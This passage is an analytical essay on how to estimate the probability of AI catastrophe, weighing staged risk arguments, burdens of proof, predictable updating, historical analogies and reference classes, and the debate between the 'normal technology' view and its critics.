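Carlsmith anticipated these objections in his report. He pointed out that existential catastrophes can also happen when some of his premises are false, so his figure is a lower bound. To check whether the number of premises was distorting the result, he rewrote the argument with three, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he admitted, this check is weak because he was used to thinking about the original six premises.

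How large the danger seems also depends on the direction of the question. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* criticizes the report for asking how a catastrophe would come about instead of how humanity would reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Listing everything that must go right to reach safety makes the danger look larger, as it did for Teshi in 2023. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls the two structures conjunctive, where disaster needs several conditions together, and disjunctive, where any one of several is enough.

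*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a person can inflate a probability by listing many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimating each. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a similar effect in 1994. People put the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%, but when others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%. A worried person who lists ten ways for AI to go wrong may become more worried simply because the list is long.

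Kaufman thinks the staged method is still worth using. He had applied it to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Yudkowsky cited his estimate as an egregious case of the fallacy, but Kaufman had used conditional probabilities, had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what result would make him sign up. He also notes that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can measure the rate at each stage, which nobody can do for Carlsmith's premises.

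A staged estimate is most useful for locating a sceptic's disagreement. To bring Carlsmith's product down to the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% by changing only the fifth premise, a sceptic would have to lower that premise from 40% to about 0.9%. They would then be 99% sure that people would regain control even after AI systems had sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Some sceptics may believe this. Others would rather spread their doubt over several premises, but then they have to say how much they doubt each one.

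### The record of absurdity

Yudkowsky objects more generally to relying on the feeling itself. He uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it sounds absurd. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, by Alexander, quotes his account. The heuristic is usually sound, since most objects do fall down. It fails when someone has better information, as with a helium balloon, and when surface appearances change over time. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had said that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky thinks people who used the heuristic to predict the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know".

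This goes too far, because we remember the absurd-sounding predictions that came true and forget most of the ones that didn't. A fair test of the heuristic would need a list of everything that sounded absurd in 1900, including failures such as perpetual motion machines. But Yudkowsky's narrower point still holds. People who call something absurd usually mean that its probability is far below 1%, and wrongly dismissing one such possibility can hurt a forecaster more than many correct dismissals help.

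Alexander replies that nobody can do without the heuristic. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as the new World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly for being absurd. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but only by assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. To check that, he would have to assume that they aren't hiding some amazing construction method. At some point everyone stops checking and trusts their judgement.

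It is hard to know when to stop investigating a claim that seems absurd. Alexander suggests keeping score. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are stopping too soon. He also suggests asking why a claim came to your attention. A random number between one and a million needs no investigation, but when a government announces a $500 billion project like Neom, you need some explanation of why it would do so if the project is impossible. He thinks a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers explain Neom. Bob similarly needs an explanation of why prominent AI scientists say their own field might end in disaster, and self-selection into the field may well provide one.

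### How much proof a strange claim needs

Karnofsky takes the reaction "that's too wild" seriously, having felt it himself, and tries to quantify it. He suspects that it usually rests on some simple way of looking at things that makes the claim very unlikely. If so, that view gives a prior, and the burden of proof is the amount of evidence needed to move from that prior to believing the claim.

Karnofsky's largest claim was a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, meaning that events in it will shape a civilisation lasting billions of years. The obvious objection is that if humanity has existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, a randomly chosen century has a chance of only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. Karnofsky answers that this century isn't random, because nearly all the growth in the world economy and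 much of the progress in science are recent. If there is a 10% chance that a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation begins within the next hundred centuries, the average chance for each of those centuries is 1 in 1,000.

For the date of transformative AI he uses a report that deliberately ignores almost everything about AI. It imagines a person who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort people have put in and that they haven't succeeded. If people had been trying for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But they had been trying for only 65 years, so the effort of the next few decades would be large compared with all the effort so far, which makes success in that time more likely.

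The table compares these starting points with the credences Karnofsky published in 2021. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to move from the starting point to Karnofsky's credence.

| Claim | Starting point | Karnofsky's credence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | 1.3 or more |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
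| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | about two thirds | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 0.1% | 15% to 30% | about 180 to 430 |

The comparison is rough because the starting points for AI refer to AGI, while Karnofsky's credences refer to AI that can automate scientific progress. Still, the table shows that claims people tend to lump together as "wild" need very different amounts of evidence. The arrival of transformative AI needs only a moderate amount, which a few solid findings about the pace of progress could supply, but the claim about the most important century needs a great deal. A person could reasonably accept Karnofsky's case for the first and reject his case for the second.

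The starting points are themselves open to dispute, and a sceptic who prefers a prior based on how rarely the world changes completely would face a much larger gap. Karnofsky accepts that some people will be left with an intuition that no such exercise captures. He objects that somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and a way of thinking that would reliably lead those people to deny it is dangerous. But the same way of thinking would give people in every other century the right answer, so his objection works only if being wrong in that one century is far worse than being wrong in the others.

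### What dismissal does to the bar

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Price defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence before convicting, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

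Price's main example of people breaking the rule is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and described such talk as "fearmongering narratives". He argues that the editors couldn't have been anywhere near certain enough to dismiss the risk when leading scientists in the field were worried about it, though he doesn't object to their doubting that it is real. On his account, people who want to dismiss the risk need to show that it is negligible, while people who want others to take it seriously need to show only that it isn't.

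The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* shows how dangerous disdain for a warning can be. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the cold could make the seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to wait, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers afterwards and reported that they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

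For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights. The 2023 sceptics' median of 0.12% is 12,000 times that rate. So a person can think the worried camp far too pessimistic and still put the risk well above the level at which Price would have them take it seriously. Some of the sceptics made this point themselves.

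This is a rule about what to do and gives no reason to raise one's credence. It also needs some limit, since otherwise anyone could demand attention by making up a large enough disaster. Price acknowledges this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, and replies that the estimated probabilities for AI are far from tiny and come from experts. That is fair, but his argument then depends on whose expertise counts, and there are major figures on both sides.

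Dismissal can also distort the evidence people use to estimate the risk. If people who are worried expect ridicule, some will keep quiet, and outsiders may conclude from their silence that few informed people are concerned. The reverse can happen in groups of worried people, if members are embarrassed to admit that they think the risk is only 0.5%. Bob and Alice would both learn more from anonymous surveys than from what people say in public.

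### A gut that expects to change its mind

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith describes a pattern he noticed in others and then in himself. A new model comes out, people try it, and many who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but often it is roughly as good as they had expected, and the only change is that they can now see it.

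Carlsmith gives an example using GPT-6, which in 2023 was a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their credence today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But suppose the model is still years away and the words "scary smart" don't yet alarm them. They guess that they would be at 20% if such a model appeared, which puts them at 18% today. When it does appear, they become alarmed and jump to 50%, although nothing has happened that they thought unlikely. If they trust that later reaction, 18% was too low.

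Carlsmith decided he had made this mistake in his own report. He had estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would arrive, which implied that once they existed, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

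The same reasoning applies to people waiting for a respectable signal. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and says they would raise it to 2% if a paper in *Nature* made the case for that risk. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, their estimate should already be at least 0.2%, twice the stated figure. The limit on how far the 2023 sceptics could expect to move also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, so someone at 99.99% should think it very unlikely that they will ever drop to 99%.

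A person can sometimes expect to grow more worried without making a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks AGI is 80% likely this century, and would carry a 1% risk if it came, should expect to go from 0.8% to 1% as it approaches. But this accounts for a rise of only a quarter, and a rise from 0.8% to 20% needs another explanation.

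Whether a future reaction deserves this trust is a matter of judgement. Someone afraid of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he thinks people should give the same weight to a later self who turns out to be calmer. Bob might reply that people judge badly when they first encounter a charming, fluent machine.

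Carlsmith also warns against using these rules to defend an old estimate. He more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, a change that by his own reasoning he should have thought less than 50% likely. The evidence may have changed that much, or the 5% may have been wrong from the start. If it was wrong, he thinks it is better to say "oops" than to stay near a bad estimate to look consistent.

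## Choosing a historical comparison

When Bob feels that an AI takeover isn't the kind of thing that happens, he is comparing it, perhaps vaguely, with other things that did or didn't happen. Alice does the same with different events. Neither can observe 2050, so both have to start from some part of the past.

A historical analogy compares AI with one past case, a reference class gives a base rate from many cases, and trend extrapolation assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. Suppose a city wants to predict when its new metro line will open. An official who remembers that the last line opened four years late, because the tunnellers hit an unmapped river, is using an analogy. One who finds that 40 of 50 lines in other cities opened late is using a reference class with a base rate of 80%. One who divides the remaining distance by the ten metres the tunnel advances each day is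 extrapolating a trend.

The unmapped river suggests what might go wrong but not how often. The 80% figure shows how often things go wrong, provided this city resembles the other 50. The rate of ten metres a day comes from this tunnel, but it is useful only if the rock ahead is like the rock behind. "AI is like electricity" can be an analogy or a claim about a whole class of technologies, and people who argue over it often interpret it differently.

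### What people compare AI with

The comparison with electricity appeals to people who expect AI to matter a great deal, but slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but many factory owners at first swapped their steam engine for one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their plants around small motors on separate machines. Narayanan makes a similar point about the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a World Bank talk. Most office work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning, but the change took a few decades and had only a small effect on productivity.

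The comparison with electricity is weaker on two points. Electricity needed wires and new buildings, while a new AI model can reach anyone with a phone on the day of its release. Electric motors also could not help factories reorganise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the argument that advanced AI could learn on the job and remove the obstacles to its own adoption. The review also explains why today's modest productivity figures are weak evidence about AI's eventual effect. Electricity had no measurable effect on productivity for decades, so we would see a slow start whether or not AI turns out to be transformative.

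The claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies depends on which start and end dates are used. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts 14 years from breakthrough to first usable product for electricity, and six each for computing and AI. For AI, it starts with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and ends with GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that few people would call a usable product. If we end with ChatGPT instead, the lag is ten years, and if we also start from the beginning of AI research in 1956, it is 66.

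The Industrial Revolution suggests larger effects and an even slower start. An IMF article (2025) reports economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power's gains came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its growth much. Narayanan also takes the period to show that nearly all work can change without people running out of it. But the machines of that period took over physical work, and people could move to jobs that relied more on their minds. If AI does those jobs too, it is not obvious what work people would move to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems come to substitute for people in much of what they do.

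Nuclear weapons suggest a much faster pace. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. A few bombs held by one government changed world politics without widespread adoption. People who use this comparison tend to expect a race between states, a risk of mass death and a need for international control.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. For example, the United States proposed in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. One of the reviewed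 works concludes that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. That lesson doesn't depend on the two technologies being similar. But this argument supports the analogy only as a source of policy ideas, because using it to estimate the probability of catastrophe would require the technologies to be alike in whatever makes catastrophe likely.

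The arrival of humans among other species most directly supports Alice's worry. Barnosky, Koch and colleagues (2004) report in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* that Australia lost nearly nine tenths of its genera of large mammals, and Africa about a fifth. Humans hunted these animals and burned their habitats without hating them, and were better than the animals at getting what they wanted. A common explanation for Africa's lower losses is that its animals had evolved alongside humans, so an optimist could conclude that a gradual introduction is much safer than a sudden one.

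Climate change also killed some of these animals, so the record is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out that people are building AI and can choose what it learns, test it, and switch it off, while mammoths had no such control over human hunters. Alice and Bob disagree about whether these advantages would hold against systems much more capable than people, so the comparison can't settle their disagreement.

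Bob's favourite comparison is with earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, periods researchers call AI winters. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. According to Narayanan's slides, radiology is projected to grow for decades.

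Two winters are too few for a useful base rate, though, and today's systems, unlike Simon's, have hundreds of millions of users. In radiology, Narayanan notes that the profession's growth doesn't seem to come from any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI, so Hinton may have been much more accurate about the technology than about the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

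### The reference class problem

Counting many historical cases instead of arguing about single ones doesn't give Bob one answer, because AI belongs to many classes with different base rates. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an example in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so his chance of benefiting is 10% by one class and 90% by the other. We could count only English people with tuberculosis, but we could also keep narrowing the class by age, doctor and year until it contains only John Smith. He hasn't gone to Madeira yet, so that class has no outcomes to count.

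In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that other accounts of probability face a version of the reference class problem, not just those that define probabilities as frequencies. He responds by treating conditional probabilities as fundamental. Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but nothing guarantees a single correct unconditional probability. In the same way, Bob can ask how likely AI is to transform society given that it is a general-purpose technology, and Alice can ask how likely it is given that it can do research. Both could be right, but each still has to settle on one number to make a decision, and Hájek's argument doesn't determine which.

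Laplace's rule of succession shows how far the choice can move a forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a series of trials with an unknown success rate, where every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (n + m + 1)

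If each year since 1956 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, there were 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But progress may depend on effort rather than time. If each doubling of research effort counts as an attempt instead, and effort has doubled 30 times and will double ten more times in the next decade, the chance is 10/41, or about 24%.

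| Way of counting | Past failures | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| Decades since 1956 | 7 | 1 | 11% |
| Doublings of effort | 30 | 10 | 24% |
| Years since AlexNet in 2012 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| Years since 1956, with a 1 in 300 chance in the first year | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |

These inputs are illustrative, the 30 doublings are an invented number, and none of the results is a serious forecast. The results range from 2.6% to 40%, although every row describes the same history and assumes the same knowledge of AI. Changing the unit from years to decades makes almost no difference. The results depend much more on the starting date, whether we count time or effort, and how likely success was at the beginning.

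Laplace's starting assumption is hard to believe here because it gives the first year a 50% chance of success. Someone who applied the rule in 1966, after ten years without success, would have put the chance of AGI by 1976 at 48%. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), the source of the exercise about the person isolated since 1956. Davidson looked at how often people have achieved other ambitious research goals and put the first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as the central value. He then counted trials in calendar years, research effort and computing power, and combined the results into an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%.

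Davidson published his estimate more than a year before ChatGPT was released. A person in 2026 could still use it as a starting point, but would then have to decide how strongly the last five years count as evidence. Even careful use of the method leaves a lot to judgement, as the range of 1% to 18% shows.

### Whether analogies steer judgement

Irrelevant details may influence which historical comparison people use. In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students to advise on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. One version included details that recalled the Second World War: refugees fled in boxcars, and officials gave the briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the first version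 recommended stronger intervention. Yet the two groups didn't differ when asked how similar the crisis was to each war, so the students were probably unaware of the influence.

Officials facing a real crisis have more at stake than students advising on a made-up one. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used documents and interviews with former officials to examine the American decisions of 1965 about Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson's advisers talked about Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler, about the Korean War, and about the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. In Khong's account, Korea influenced them most. They took it to show that American troops could stop a communist invasion, but also that pushing too hard might bring China into the war, as it had in 1950. This helps explain why Johnson escalated gradually instead of choosing the heavier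 attacks that some of his military advisers wanted.

Khong's evidence suggests that the Korean analogy influenced the decision and was not merely an excuse for it. An adviser who only wanted an excuse for war could have relied on Munich, which carries no warning about China. The caution in the chosen plan is harder to explain unless officials took Korea seriously. Still, we can't tell from the documents what Johnson would have done if the Korean War had never happened. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalation and argued that Vietnam was unlike Korea. His doubts about the comparison may have led him to oppose the war, or they may have followed from his opposition.

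Experiments can separate the two by assigning comparisons at random. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about an imaginary city that described crime as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. About three quarters of those who read "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read "virus". *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), by Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers, reported no effect of the metaphor in four follow-up experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect again in new experiments in 2015 and argued that opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime. If a single word does change people's views on crime, the effect is probably small and hard to replicate.

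Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also found little effect from wording alone in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Their analysis covered 815 Americans who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think" and make decisions, while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The humanlike wording made no substantial difference to whether people expected to lose control of AI, thought safety testing worked, or expected AI to replace doctors.

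A separate group of 97 read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views did change substantially. One of those articles compared AI's growing capabilities to the power of nuclear weapons. The comparison may have contributed, but Hou and colleagues didn't test it separately from the articles' arguments and explicit warnings. They also measured opinions immediately after a single reading session, so their results don't show whether years of humanlike language would have an effect.

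Outside experiments, people choose their own comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked members of the public for metaphors for AI and treated the answers as evidence of perceptions that people may find hard to put into words. This is a sensible way to learn what people think, but it assumes that metaphors express opinions, so it can't show whether metaphors also cause them. Someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

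The evidence supports the view that comparisons shape opinions and that opinions shape which comparisons people choose. Comparisons probably have the most influence on people who have thought little about the subject. The 2023 participants had already heard most of the comparisons, and each camp favoured the ones that matched its conclusions. Participants could check whether their conclusions are driving their choice by also accepting the parts of a comparison that don't suit them. If Bob cites electricity because its effects came slowly, he should also accept that they eventually reached almost everyone. If Alice cites the extinction of large mammals, she should consider why most of Africa's survived.

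### The case for slow diffusion, and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case for comparing AI to past technologies. They count even electricity as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because each step happens at its own speed: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt.

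A delay at any stage delays the effect. Passing the bar exam doesn't make a model a useful legal product, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each version was safe before letting it drive in harder conditions. Institutions can be even slower, and air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

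Their main statistical evidence shows the difference between having used AI and relying on it. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study's estimate of the resulting rise in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI saved about a quarter of an hour. These figures are more than two years old, so they are better evidence of the gap between access and use than of AI's present effect.

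The newsletter makes the same objection to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares it with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's spread feels faster than it is because everyone now gets each new capability at once and must keep deciding whether to use it. Buyers of early home internet connections, by contrast, had years to get used to the idea while prices fell. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI's spread the fastest in history, but it relies on the number of users, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

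*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Their essay had cited hospital software for predicting sepsis, which missed two thirds of cases, and criminal risk scores that still rely on decades-old statistics. The reply calls these relics of the 2010s, when careful institutions took a long time to buy AI systems. Doctors now consult a chatbot without asking the hospital. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update from its developer, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

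The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used AI for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys asked different questions and probably reached different groups of doctors. A doctor who once checked a treatment plan with ChatGPT could count as a user in the first but not the second. People can therefore cite whichever survey fits the speed of adoption they already expect.

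The more serious part of the reply is that, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the important users of AI are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models better than anyone, and already use them in research. If that research speeds up, it may produce systems that can get round the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. This scenario is closer to the history of nuclear weapons than to that of electricity, because a few organisations could bring about the change before most firms had reorganised.

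Narayanan and Kapoor's record of slow adoption is therefore strong evidence about when hospitals and law firms will change, but much weaker evidence about what a few well-funded laboratories might do. Their essay also explicitly excludes military AI, one of the three uses that matter most to their opponents. Their answer about the laboratories is that AI must learn from use in the world. The reply's counterexample is a teenager who learns to drive in a few months, which suggests that learning from experience need not take decades. One reader objected that evolution may already have given people the necessary brain circuits, so they only have to connect them to a car's controls. That would give teenagers an advantage that engineers can't simply program into a machine.

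The two sides also disagree about when a reference class is available. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of AI catastrophe have no useful reference class, and call the risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. The reply points out that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The base rate of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years would barely change even if a leader announced an attack on television.

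That is a good objection to treating the two risks as different in kind. But a base rate from one event is still more than we have for AI catastrophe, and the reply admits that the AI case is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict how AI will spread but deny that any past cases help to estimate its worst outcomes. These views are in tension, but a person could hold both consistently because history contains many examples of adoption and none of extinction by technology. That person would then have to call the risk unknown rather than small.

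The reply gives the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as its example of trusting a base rate too much. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups, "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases, and "base-raters", who thought that the world rarely changes very quickly. The growthers were right. The reply also mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, when the base rate was the better guide. A fair comparison of extrapolation and base rates would need many more examples of each kind.

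*But AI is Different* warns that people worried about AI can dismiss any reassuring precedent by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would be different. If someone points out that people have controlled coerced populations, for instance, they can reply that no such population was smarter than its controllers. Each reply may be reasonable, but if every comparison can be dismissed this way, no historical evidence can count against their view. One commenter replied that placing an unprecedented system in a familiar class is just as hard to justify. Both points are right, so "AI is different" is most useful when it names a difference people could look for. For example, we could test the claim that AI will speed up its own adoption by measuring whether firms with better models reorganise sooner.

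### Whether the dispute is about the course of history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that such disputes are mainly philosophical disagreements about how history moves. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "sceptics", and set aside whether the transformation would be good or bad. On their account, anyone taking a position has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.

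Their best example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a "singularity" in the 2040s, and the physicist Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but a new one always takes over, so overall growth stays exponential. Modis thinks overall growth follows an S-curve too. Their views can be illustrated by comparing something that starts at 1 and doubles every year with an S-curve that starts at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

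| Years | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, so the data fit both accounts. Each side has made a poor forecast. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams, a forerunner of Kurzweil, extrapolated from coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

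If Fisher and Severini are right, people should still disagree after they agree about the technology, and news about AI should do little to narrow their disagreement. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study fit the first prediction, because their disagreement about growth was almost entirely about AI's economic effects, not the pace of AI progress. The second prediction fits less well, because news apparently did bring the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters closer together on AI's impact, and it seems unlikely that they had all revised their philosophy of history.

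The claim also explains disagreement about AI's dangers less well than disagreement about how much AI will change the world. Most members of both 2023 camps were transformationalists about the technology, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed widely. Fisher and Severini deliberately left the question of danger out of their paper, which limits how much of the wider dispute their explanation covers.

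They also overstate what a transformationalist has to believe. In their view, someone who expects AGI soon must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows stable long-term patterns, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. But a system that does the work of a research laboratory would change society whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. Progress that follows an S-curve would also be enough if it levelled off far above human ability. In the table above, even the curve that levels off grows almost a thousandfold.

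They are more persuasive about people who call the transformation inevitable. Anyone who is certain of it has to be certain about each of these questions, and believing that it is inevitable can also speed up the predicted race. Someone who thinks transformation is 40% likely can be unsure about each question and still take the possibility seriously.

### A scale made of analogies

The Technological Richter Scale lets a survey ask which past technologies people would compare AI to. Nate Silver introduced the scale in *On the Edge*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Level 5 is a product that matters within its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper. Level 6 ranges from Post-it notes to around the video recorder, and Level 7 from credit cards to social media. Level 8 includes cars, electricity and the internet,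 and Level 9 includes fire, the wheel, the printing press and agriculture. A Level 10 technology begins a new epoch for the planet, and Silver's example is AI taking humanity's dominant position.

The scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each level represents ten times the impact of the one below. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to end up at Level 7 or Level 9 has an average of 8, the same as someone who is sure of Level 8. But if Level 7 counts as one unit of impact, the first person expects 50.5 units on average and the second expects ten. If a survey reports only average levels, these two people appear to agree.

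Silver also built a base rate into the scale by supposing that inventions become about ten times rarer with each level. If that held at every level, only about one in ten technologies that reach Level 8 would go on to Level 9 or 10. The LEAP panel's experts gave AI an average chance of 35% of reaching either level by 2040, so they must think AI is unlike most Level 8 technologies. They may well be right, and there are too few inventions at the top levels to check whether Silver's rule holds there.

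People also disagree about how to rank past inventions. Silver places nuclear weapons at Level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, though he concedes that their effect on daily life may be hard to see. A dangerous but little-used AI system could also reach Level 9 if potential harm counts, but not if only actual effects do. Two people who expect the same future could therefore choose different levels.

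Some people see little separation between the upper levels. Mowshowitz thought that AI would reach Level 8 even without major improvements on the models of the time, and found it hard to imagine a world where AI reached 9 and didn't soon reach 10. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* reserves 10 for AI that can do almost anything people can, together with equally capable robots and major advances in materials and manufacturing, and ranks this above the Industrial Revolution. An economist who picks 9 may be imagining an unusually large version of electricity, while Mowshowitz would see 9 as a brief stage on the way to something with no technological precedent.

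## Whether intuitions formed by the past can be trusted about a break with it

Comparisons with electricity or the Industrial Revolution assume that AI's effects will stay within the range that history has already covered. Bob's feeling that an AI takeover isn't the kind of thing that happens depends on the same assumption. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. People learned their sense of the normal pace of change from recent decades.
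2. A sense learned in this way is accurate when the future resembles the period people learned it from.
3. The future with AI will resemble that period.
4. So people can trust their sense of the normal pace of change when they think about AI.

Bob needs evidence other than his sense of what is normal to support the claim that the future will resemble the past, because his disagreement with Alice is about whether that sense applies to AI.

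### How people learn what is normal

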